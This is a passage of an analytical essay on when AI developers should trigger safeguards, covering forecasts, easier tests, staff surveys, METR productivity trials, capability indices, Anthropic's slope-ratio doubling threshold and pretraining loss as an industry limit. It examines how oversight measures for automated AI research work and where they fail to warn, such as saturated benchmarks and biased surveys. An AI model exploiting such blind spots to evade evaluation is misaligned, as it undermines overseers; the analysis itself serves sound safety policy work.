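Opponents also point to the drawbacks of the safeguards themselves. Anthropic's classifiers use extra computation and sometimes block legitimate requests. Developers who start early may also build the wrong safeguard, and Google says that it cannot always anticipate which protections more advanced models will need. Anthropic later called the cost of ASL-3 reasonable, which is fairly reassuring. But the company doubts that this will hold for higher levels, and cites a report in which RAND calls the strongest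 standard of security for model weights currently impossible.

A developer can answer much of this objection by dividing the work into stages. Planning, hiring and small trials cost little, so the developer can start them while the forecast probability of reaching the threshold is still low, and hold off on measures that seriously slow research until the probability is higher.

Forecasts are harder to verify than test results. A regulator can repeat a test, but can't observe a 30 percent chance, and a single outcome can't show that the estimate was wrong. Anthropic found that when it acted while unsure about its own models, it had only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. If a developer publishes the data, formula and date of each forecast, outsiders can at least check that it followed an agreed procedure. The EU Code's timeline estimates could provide part of that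 record.

Measured thresholds require judgement as well. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that companies' thresholds for biological weapons refer to "significant" or "meaningful" help, and that developers must decide what these words mean. Still, outsiders can examine a test result more easily than a prediction, so a forecast is a better basis for a company's own preparations than for a legal penalty.

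The people with the best data for a forecast usually work for the developer, which may prefer a late date if an early one would slow its research, or an early date if it wants to impress investors. Independent forecasters reduce this problem but may be less accurate. In late 2023, Google DeepMind asked superforecasters when leading models would reach its critical levels, and for some levels the answers were as early as 2025 or 2027. But superforecasters did poorly in Todd's review of more recent forecasts. A developer could commit to using the higher of an internal and an external probability, which would make it harder to delay a safeguard with a convenient forecast but cause more false alarms.

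Too many false alarms may lead people to stop responding. Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* applies the cost-loss rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, the ratio of cost to loss is 60/600, or 10 percent. Under the rule, the boy should raise the alarm even if he is 90 percent sure that there is no wolf. But the villagers stop coming after a few false alarms, so following the rule can leave the flock unprotected.

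Roulston and Smith then suppose that people respond more often when warnings require a higher probability. In their simplest version, people respond to 60 percent of warnings if the trigger is 60 percent. Even if responding costs almost nothing, the best trigger is about 58 percent, close to the 60 percent that Britain's severe weather service used for early warnings. This version assumes that forecasters give high probabilities as often as low ones. When high probabilities are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the trigger reduces the total cost by less than 5 percent.

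Unlike the boy who cried wolf, a developer can commit its staff to respond to an alarm even after earlier ones were false. That commitment may not last, since companies have already loosened their safety policies when the rules became inconvenient. Publishing the expected number of false alarms in advance would help. If a developer acts when the forecast chance of crossing the threshold within the lead time is 30 percent, about 70 percent of its alarms can be expected to be false, even if its forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

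## Easier tests and research speed as early signals

A developer can use leading indicators to decide when to test a model more closely. One kind is an easier test, which a model should be able to pass before it can do the dangerous task. Another is the speed of the developer's own research, which can help it judge whether AI is automating AI research.

### Why an easier test can lead

A test score that rises with a dangerous ability gives early warning only if models reach the test's alert threshold well before they reach the capability threshold. Tests of component skills often meet this condition, because a long task fails if any one step fails. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes five steps, and a model succeeds at each step half the time, independently of the others. It will complete the whole attack only 0.5^5, or about 3 percent, of the time, which a test with 100 tasks can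 barely distinguish from zero. To complete 60 percent of attacks, the model has to succeed at each step about 90 percent of the time. If the odds of success at each step quadruple every year, going from 50 to 90 percent takes about 19 months. A developer testing the steps separately would have most of that time as warning.

The steps needed to cause harm differ in difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing those that experts consider bottlenecks, such as the laboratory skills a novice would need to make a biological weapon. Failing a test of the hardest bottleneck is the strongest evidence that a model is safe, but once a model passes, few obstacles remain. Testing an easier step gives more warning but also more false alarms. A developer that prepares in stages could start planning when a model passes the easier test and begin the expensive work when it passes the harder one.

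The Forum's 2025 report says quick tests should correlate strongly with broader capabilities, distinguish between the best models, and give similar results when testers rephrase the questions. Its examples include LAB-Bench for practical biology research, WMDP for knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, and SWE-bench for fixing real software bugs. It also recommends general knowledge tests as leading indicators, because they can show jumps that specialised tests miss. Another indicator it recommends is perplexity on scientific text, which developers can measure before ordinary benchmarks work. The report suggests giving partial credit on very hard tasks.

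But correlation alone is a weak reason to expect an early warning, since a general knowledge score may rise at the same time as the dangerous ability or after it. The Forum concedes that nobody can yet reliably predict how a benchmark improvement translates into real-world ability.

### Checking the easier test against the full one

To validate a quick test, a developer can run it and the full test on the same models. The worrying cases are models that fail the quick test but pass the full one, because the developer would have cleared them based on the quick test alone. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using realistic simulations, such as novices attempting harmless laboratory work with and without a model, to find which quick-test scores correspond to real help. Without such data, developers can compare results with those of human experts. If a novice using the model still does much worse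 than an expert, the bottleneck probably remains, assuming the danger begins near expert level.

Few models have passed a full test of a dangerous ability, so this kind of validation is weak. If five models have passed the full test and all five also passed the quick one, the quick test could still miss up to 45 percent of dangerous models, at 95 percent confidence. Adding 50 weaker models to the comparison may produce a strong correlation, but it doesn't reduce that figure.

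Experts can also choose the wrong bottleneck. A model that can't think up new biological threats may help an attacker in some other way. An attacker could combine a model that has good ideas with another that is good at carrying them out.

A high score on an easier test can overstate ability. METR's *Notes* report that about half of recent AI agents' code changes that passed SWE-bench Verified would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. Such an overestimate is tolerable if the resulting alert leads only to more testing.

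### When models pass everything

A quick test can no longer rule anything out once most new models pass it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models went from low single-digit scores on SWE-bench to saturating it in two years. On CORE-Bench, which requires a model to reproduce the results of published research, they went from about 20 percent to saturation in 15 months. METR introduced a longer set of software tasks in January 2026, and its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, already describes the set as nearly saturated.

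Once the easier test has given its warning, the developer can write a harder version, run the full test, or treat the capability threshold as possibly reached. If a test stays useful for only 15 months, work on its replacement has to start almost immediately to avoid a period without a useful test.

Tests without a maximum score can stay useful for longer. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so the comparison between models is more informative than the figure alone. Even so, the 2025 result was close to the skilled person's result months before the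 large rise in Anthropic's code output, so this test could have given a warning.

### A developer's own research as evidence

For most dangers, a company can't judge a model by what its own staff do with it, because an attacker may try harder. Google makes an exception for AI research because it doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into it than Google does. It may therefore use evidence about its own progress alongside tests. This reasoning is sound if staff learn to use new models quickly, but if they are slow, the measured research speed will understate what the models can do.

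Google has two critical levels for AI research. A model reaches the "acceleration" level when people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Measuring research speed can only confirm that a model has reached this level. The "automation" level requires AI that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Research would probably speed up well before that, so measuring its speed can give warning of automation.

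Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, propose a different threshold. They consider most of a company's research and engineering automated when giving up AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half the engineers and researchers. To see this coming, they suggest tracking how much code agents write on their own, whether agents can do tasks that take people weeks, and how helpful technical staff find the agents. They also say that most of the necessary safety practices take more than two years to prepare, which is likely longer than the warning any of these indicators would give.

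### METR's trials with developers

The most direct way to measure AI's effect on productivity is an experiment. METR ran one from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster (METR, 2026).

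A second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial needed 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new participants needed 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

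METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and those who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable. It is a poor long-term trigger because it becomes less reliable as AI becomes more useful, though the growing number of refusals was itself a signal of that usefulness.

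The substitutes are less expensive but less rigorous. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 coding sessions would have taken without AI. The estimated savings for seven METR staff ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, which METR treats as upper bounds. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, and they expected a multiple of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Repeating the survey could show whether the effect is growing, but the answers are too uncertain for a trigger set at a particular multiple.

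### Anthropic's eightfold rise in code

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's merged code in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they could produce four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

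Kwa (2026), writing for METR, uses a standard economic model to estimate what the rise in code means for research:

researcher output = (code output)^β

Both outputs are multiples of their level before AI, and β is the share of working time that researchers used to spend on coding. Kwa assumes that β is one half and that AI doesn't speed up any other work. Eight times the code then gives √8, or 2.8, times the research output. This multiple barely changes with how easily code can replace other kinds of work, but it falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI mainly speeds up less important code. METR's first trial gives a rough estimate that AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function. If that is also true, the multiple falls to about 2.

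Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree. Researchers may be writing a lot of code of little value, or spending more time coding because it has become more fun.

Research also needs computing power, so the overall pace of progress rises by less than researcher output. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the pace is roughly proportional to researcher output raised to the power of 0.55 when compute stays the same. The table applies both formulas to Anthropic's quarterly figures.

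| Quarter | Merged code per person | Implied researcher output | Implied pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last of 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| First of 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Second of 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

These results are consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling its pace of progress, the condition for one of its thresholds. Under the two formulas, a doubling requires about 12.4 times the original amount of code. If merged code keeps growing by 38 percent a quarter, as it did between the last two rows, that takes about four more months, or about ten if AI-written code is 1.83 times as wordy. The code figures therefore confirm that individual researchers had already become faster, but they give several months' warning of a doubling in the overall pace. That is enough time for some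 safeguards, but not for a year-long security overhaul.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

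The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 45 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Five employees initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted only those five and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. In the survey, Anthropic also told employees that it would use the survey to help rule the threshold in or out, and asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

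METR accepted the conclusion largely because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been public for months with no credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it came too late to trigger safeguards. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up progress without full automation, for example by carrying out all the research while people chose its direction.

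A question about the next three months could still be a useful leading indicator. METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1 percent. A later survey shows why more respondents are needed. In it, 4 of 18 people thought the much stronger Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its tools, a smaller share than the 5 of 16 who had first given a higher answer for Opus 4.6. METR also suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and research spending.

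### The pace of public discoveries

Outsiders can't see a company's merged code, but they can count published discoveries. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in pace around January 2026 and found the sharpest rise in disclosed software vulnerabilities. The cURL project disclosed 36 by late June, up from 9 in all of 2025. OpenSSL disclosed 39 by early August, at least 18 of them found by AI, up from 6 in all of 2025. The most severe flaws increased less. The number that attackers are known to have exploited rose 10 percent in the first half of 2026, while the total number of disclosed vulnerabilities rose 45 percent.

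These counts could have given some warning of dangerous hacking ability. The rise at cURL was clear by June, and OpenAI determined only in August that Astra might have reached its Critical level. But the lead was short, partly because projects tend to disclose a flaw only after fixing it.

METR found a likely acceleration in mathematics but had trouble measuring it. Researchers posted twice as many combinatorics papers in July 2026 as in January, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. Lists of famous problems are a better guide to value, but too few of the problems are solved to show a trend.

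The records closest to AI research showed no clear change. METR examined seven series on algorithms, including public contests to train small AI models faster, and found no acceleration comparable to the one in vulnerabilities. It noted that companies might be keeping their discoveries secret, which the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February makes more plausible. AI may not have caused that improvement, but anyone relying on the public algorithm records in August would have missed it.

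### Testing what people still do better

Anthropic says that people are still better at choosing problems and deciding which results to trust, so a test of that judgement measures a bottleneck in automating research. In one such test, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher was about to take an unhelpful detour, and asked Claude models what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whose next step was better. The best model beat the researcher 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

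The standard error of each figure is about 4 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real. But Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researcher did badly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. The 20 percent figure is more useful for ruling out full automation.

METR proposes another measure, the expenditure horizon. This is the largest budget at which an AI agent improves something more than a person would for the same money. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did, and the highest horizon was about $3,000.

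METR calls faster growth in AI capabilities a lagging measure of automated research because it appears only after a model has the new capabilities. The expenditure horizon could rise earlier, while agents still contribute little to overall progress. If agents outperformed people at every budget across all of AI research, that would already meet many companies' definitions of automation, so a developer would need to set its alert at a much smaller horizon.

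## Capability indices as triggers

An easier test usually gives one warning and then saturates. A capability index can last longer because it combines many benchmarks, and its makers can add harder ones as models master the old ones. Anthropic uses an index to judge whether AI is speeding up the company's progress, and in July 2026 a group of researchers proposed a similar measurement for the whole industry. Both methods depend on how fast the index is rising, which is much harder to determine than its level.

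### One scale for models and benchmarks

School examiners often have to compare pupils who took different exams. They use item response theory, which estimates the pupils' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the same idea to AI models in the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

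expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model should score 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. WeirdML, a machine-learning test, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. If a model improves from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore distinguishes well between models near its difficulty level, but barely distinguishes between models far above it. A model at 170 should score 99.4 percent, and one at 180 should score 99.9 percent.

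Nobody runs every model on every benchmark, so most of the table of scores is empty. The formula can still be used to compare models that have no test in common. If one model scores 50 percent on a benchmark with a difficulty of 130, and another scores 50 percent on one with a difficulty of 150, the second model is 20 points ahead. But other models' scores must link the two benchmarks, or there would be no way to tell how much harder one is than the other. The calculation also doesn't adjust for why scores are missing, so if developers publish only their flattering results, their models will look more capable than they are.

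In its 2026 Bayesian version of the index, Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, as ranges of plausible values. It reports the average for each model with a 90 percent interval. Each benchmark has its own noise level, so erratic benchmarks have less influence. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the benchmark scores.

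Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent. A new model that scored above 90 percent on all but three of its benchmarks would therefore get no ECI score until somebody tested it on harder ones.

### The time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures ability in units that are easier to understand. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and sets each task's length as the average time of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve relating its success rate to task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. For GPT-5, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes of human work, regardless of how long the agent took.

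Time horizons have grown exponentially, so it is natural to measure the rate of progress in doublings per year. If the doubling time fell from the seven months that Bengio and colleagues cite to the four months in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the rate would be 1.75 times as high.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

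However, equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A steadily improving series of models would seem to speed up between 2 and 30 minutes and slow down afterwards.

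The test sets also have too few long tasks to measure the most capable models. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used until November 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if the horizon doubles every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress.

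### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for the rate of AI progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the April 2026 version, which sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" compared with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. It must also be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automated research or engineering rather than, for instance, more staff or computing power.

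In Anthropic's example of doubling, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At double that rate, one year brings two years' progress, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

The threshold is partly a forecast trigger because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. To measure an observed doubling, Anthropic introduced a slope ratio in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, its April 2026 report on that model's abilities and risks.

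### Mythos Preview and the upward bend

Anthropic's AECI adapts Epoch AI's method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* introduced. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few benchmarks and models link the internal results to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

To calculate the slope ratio, Anthropic plots its own models' scores by date, keeping only models that beat all their predecessors. It then splits the series at a breakpoint, fits a straight line to each part and divides the later slope by the earlier one. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. It also recalculated the index without some groups of benchmarks and models. The slope still increased, but the size of the increase varied considerably.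 Mythos Preview's score was very uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

The first condition was arguably met, since the index had bent upwards and most of the range was above two. Anthropic still concluded that AI had not caused a doubling.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the gains it could identify, who said they had made these gains without significant help from the AI models of the time. If that is right, the second condition is not met. But Anthropic considers the details too sensitive to publish, so only a few outside reviewers could examine them.

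Anthropic also argued that the slope reflected work done before Mythos Preview existed, so even if AI had caused the bend, earlier models would be responsible. That matters for judging Mythos Preview, but it offers little reassurance about the company's rate of progress, because if weaker models had already sped up research, a stronger one would probably speed it up more.

Anthropic also estimated that doubling the rate of overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the roughly fourfold gain that staff reported. If progress rises as a power of productivity, these figures imply an exponent of about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by about 30 percent. With the exponent of 0.55 that Greenblatt suggested, a real fourfold gain would slightly more than double the rate of progress. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the exponent, which nobody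 has measured well.

Anthropic investigated early claims that the model had made major discoveries and found that the discoveries were smaller than claimed. In some cases, the model had competently carried out a person's plan. Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

Anthropic reached this verdict mainly because its staff, who had used the model extensively, did not think it was close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. The company was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

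### A jump or a faster trend

For some months, the bend in the trend looked like a one-off. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the earlier trend line, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored close to it. Opus 4.7 did not lower the slope ratio because the method counts only models that set a new record. Mythos 5 did set one, at 161.29, but Anthropic placed it on the long-run trend and again found no sustained doubling due to AI. According to Anthropic's card for Opus 5, the model was about as good at AI research as Mythos 5 and did not cross the threshold either. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still rated the model well below its own human researchers.

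A single jump can easily look like a faster trend. Suppose an index has been rising 10 points a year. After the breakpoint, a developer releases a model every three months, and the third gains an extra 5 points. The three models score 0, 2.5 and 10 points above the level at the breakpoint, which gives a slope of 20 points a year and a ratio of new slope to old of 2. If the old pace then resumes, four more models bring the ratio down to about 1.4. The developer would need that additional year to be fairly confident that the doubling was not real. If it were real, waiting would have allowed an extra year of progress at the old pace.

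By autumn, the evidence for a lasting acceleration was stronger. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it called a factor above 2 plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

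METR spent eleven weeks investigating at Anthropic, with access to internal data on released and unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

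Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. That rate would still be a substantial acceleration, but it is below Anthropic's threshold.

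### Assigning the cause

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's access makes its judgement more credible than an outsider's, but readers can't check the 80 percent figure.

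Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold also depends on the baseline. The April wording compares progress with the rate expected without significant AI contributions. On a strict reading, AI alone would have to double that rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's estimates to derive an AI-driven speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which is 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale and so falls short.

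Cotra says the July version instead measures the doubling against the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and requires only that the doubling is plausibly due to automation. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" it.

Cotra also estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress would at first require researchers to work about four to nine times as fast. After several months, they would have to work perhaps ten times as fast, because the easier ideas would run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain. The estimates are surprisingly close, but Cotra's rests on a simple model and the staff's is self-reported.

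### The baseline and the breakpoint

The table shows how much the ratio depends on the method.

| Analysis of Anthropic's models | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, up to Mythos Preview, with three breakpoints | 1.86 to 4.3 |
| Anterola and colleagues, Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 2.66 |
| Anterola and colleagues, Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 3.29 |
| METR, since October 2025 | 1.9 |
| METR, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
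| dprkay, allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |

The ratio is more sensitive to noise when it is measured over a short window. Anterola and colleagues read scores of 145 for Opus 4.5, 152 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview from Anthropic's graph. If the Mythos Preview score were wrong by up to 3 points in either direction, the ratio would be between about 2.2 and 3.2 when measured from Opus 4.5, over 134 days, and between about 2.2 and 4.4 when measured from Opus 4.6, over 61 days.

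Moving the breakpoint can't solve this if progress speeds up gradually. Suppose the pace rises steadily from 10 to 30 points a year over two years. A breakpoint after six months gives a ratio of 1.8, one after a year gives 1.67, and one after 18 months gives 1.57. None of these ratios reaches two, although the pace has tripled. Epoch AI acknowledges that its test assumes a single breakpoint and that real accelerations may be more continuous.

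In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI examined whether AI capabilities had accelerated. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite on a particular date, to four measures of ability. It repeatedly fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well the curve predicted the next six months. Three of the four measures showed an acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of maths tests. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as non-reasoning ones. Several other curves predicted nearly as well, so the study could not establish a precise growth rate.

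This makes the choice of baseline crucial. If Anthropic compared today's progress with the period before reasoning models, it could find a doubling that began in 2024, when AI was probably contributing little to research. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it includes much of that acceleration. But a baseline that keeps moving forward would hide a gradual acceleration. If progress speeds up by 30 percent every year and the developer always compares it with the year before, the ratio stays at 1.3, even though progress is 3.7 times as fast after five years.

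### What the benchmarks leave out

An index covers only abilities that benchmarks measure, and most benchmarks have answers that a computer can check. Developers can use reinforcement learning on such tasks, so models may improve faster on them than on other work. The fourth measure in Epoch AI's study, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers had not been training their models for those conditions. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

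In its November 2026 capability update, by Kinniment and colleagues, METR tried to fill some of this gap by adding much longer tasks and open-ended ones that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when they needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

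A doubling on well-specified tasks may therefore overstate progress towards fully automated research, which requires good judgement about what to study. It can still be a sound warning that AI is speeding up parts of the work. Other measures can differ even more. For example, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast in 2026.

### A shared threshold for the industry

Anterola and colleagues want a rate threshold that outsiders can check and every company can accept. OpenAI's framework describes a model that sustains, for several months, a pace at which a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google's "acceleration" level has no number. Anterola and colleagues combine the two in a proposed threshold, which a company crosses if a model speeds progress up to at least five times the trend rate for at least three months.

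This represents the same amount of extra progress as Anthropic's doubling. Three months at five times the normal rate bring 15 months of normal progress, 12 more than usual. A year at double the rate brings 24 months, also 12 more than usual.

Outsiders would calculate the company's rate from the ECI scores and release dates of its record-setting models:

rate = (newer score − older score) / (newer date − older date)

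The two models have to be at least three months apart, and the baseline comes from a fixed period. Anterola and colleagues tried the method on Anthropic's figures. Anthropic's models gained 16.4 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times as much, between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. To cross the threshold, they would have had to gain about 20 points in three months.

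The method is simple, and its main advantage is that a regulator could repeat it. But it is very lenient as a safety trigger. A company that advanced at four times the old rate for a year would make three extra years of progress without crossing the threshold. Anterola and colleagues describe it as a minimum and leave companies free to adopt stricter rules.

Their most useful argument is that a company could respond to faster progress without first settling whether AI caused it. The threshold formally applies to progress that AI brings about, so someone would have to confirm the cause, perhaps by checking whether computing power grew unusually fast. But faster progress leaves less time to prepare for weapons, hacking and other dangers, whatever causes it.

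### Steady growth and particular dangers

A rate trigger does not fire when progress is steady, however dangerous the models become. Suppose the best model's index score is 150 and rises by 14 points every year, so the slope ratio stays at 1. A test of a dangerous ability has a difficulty of 170 and the same slope as ARC-AGI. The best model's expected score on the test is 1.5 percent at first, 22 percent after one year, 84 percent after two and 99 percent after three.

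An index also averages over many abilities, so it can't show which danger is approaching. For example, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because dedicated tests and trials on real software showed that the model could find unknown security flaws and often exploit them. The slope ratio played no part in that decision and would have been just as high if the gains had come entirely from harmless skills.

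A developer therefore still needs separate thresholds for hacking, weapons and other dangers, but it can use the rate of progress to adjust how early they trigger a warning. Suppose it tests each time effective compute grows fourfold and needs six months for testing and safeguards. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the safety buffer has to be 12.6-fold. If the rate of progress doubles, effective compute grows 100-fold a year and the buffer has to be 40-fold.

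## Pretraining loss as a shared limit

A capability index needs models that can already answer benchmark questions, and enough benchmarks that the best models haven't mastered. Pretraining loss needs neither, and a developer can measure it at any point in a run. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it as a basis for limits that competing companies would all follow. Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic twelve days later with the company's own loss curve and three objections.

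### Why loss is attractive

Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce its loss, so the developer already calculates the loss constantly. Checking it on held-out text, which the model never trains on, adds very little work. Testers don't have to coax an answer out of the model, and there is no perfect score for models to reach. Lorica observes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

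Loss also falls predictably as compute grows, so a company could check before a training run whether the model would cross a limit. *GPT 4.5*, notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them as saying that lower loss brings greater intelligence in ways that are hard to specify.

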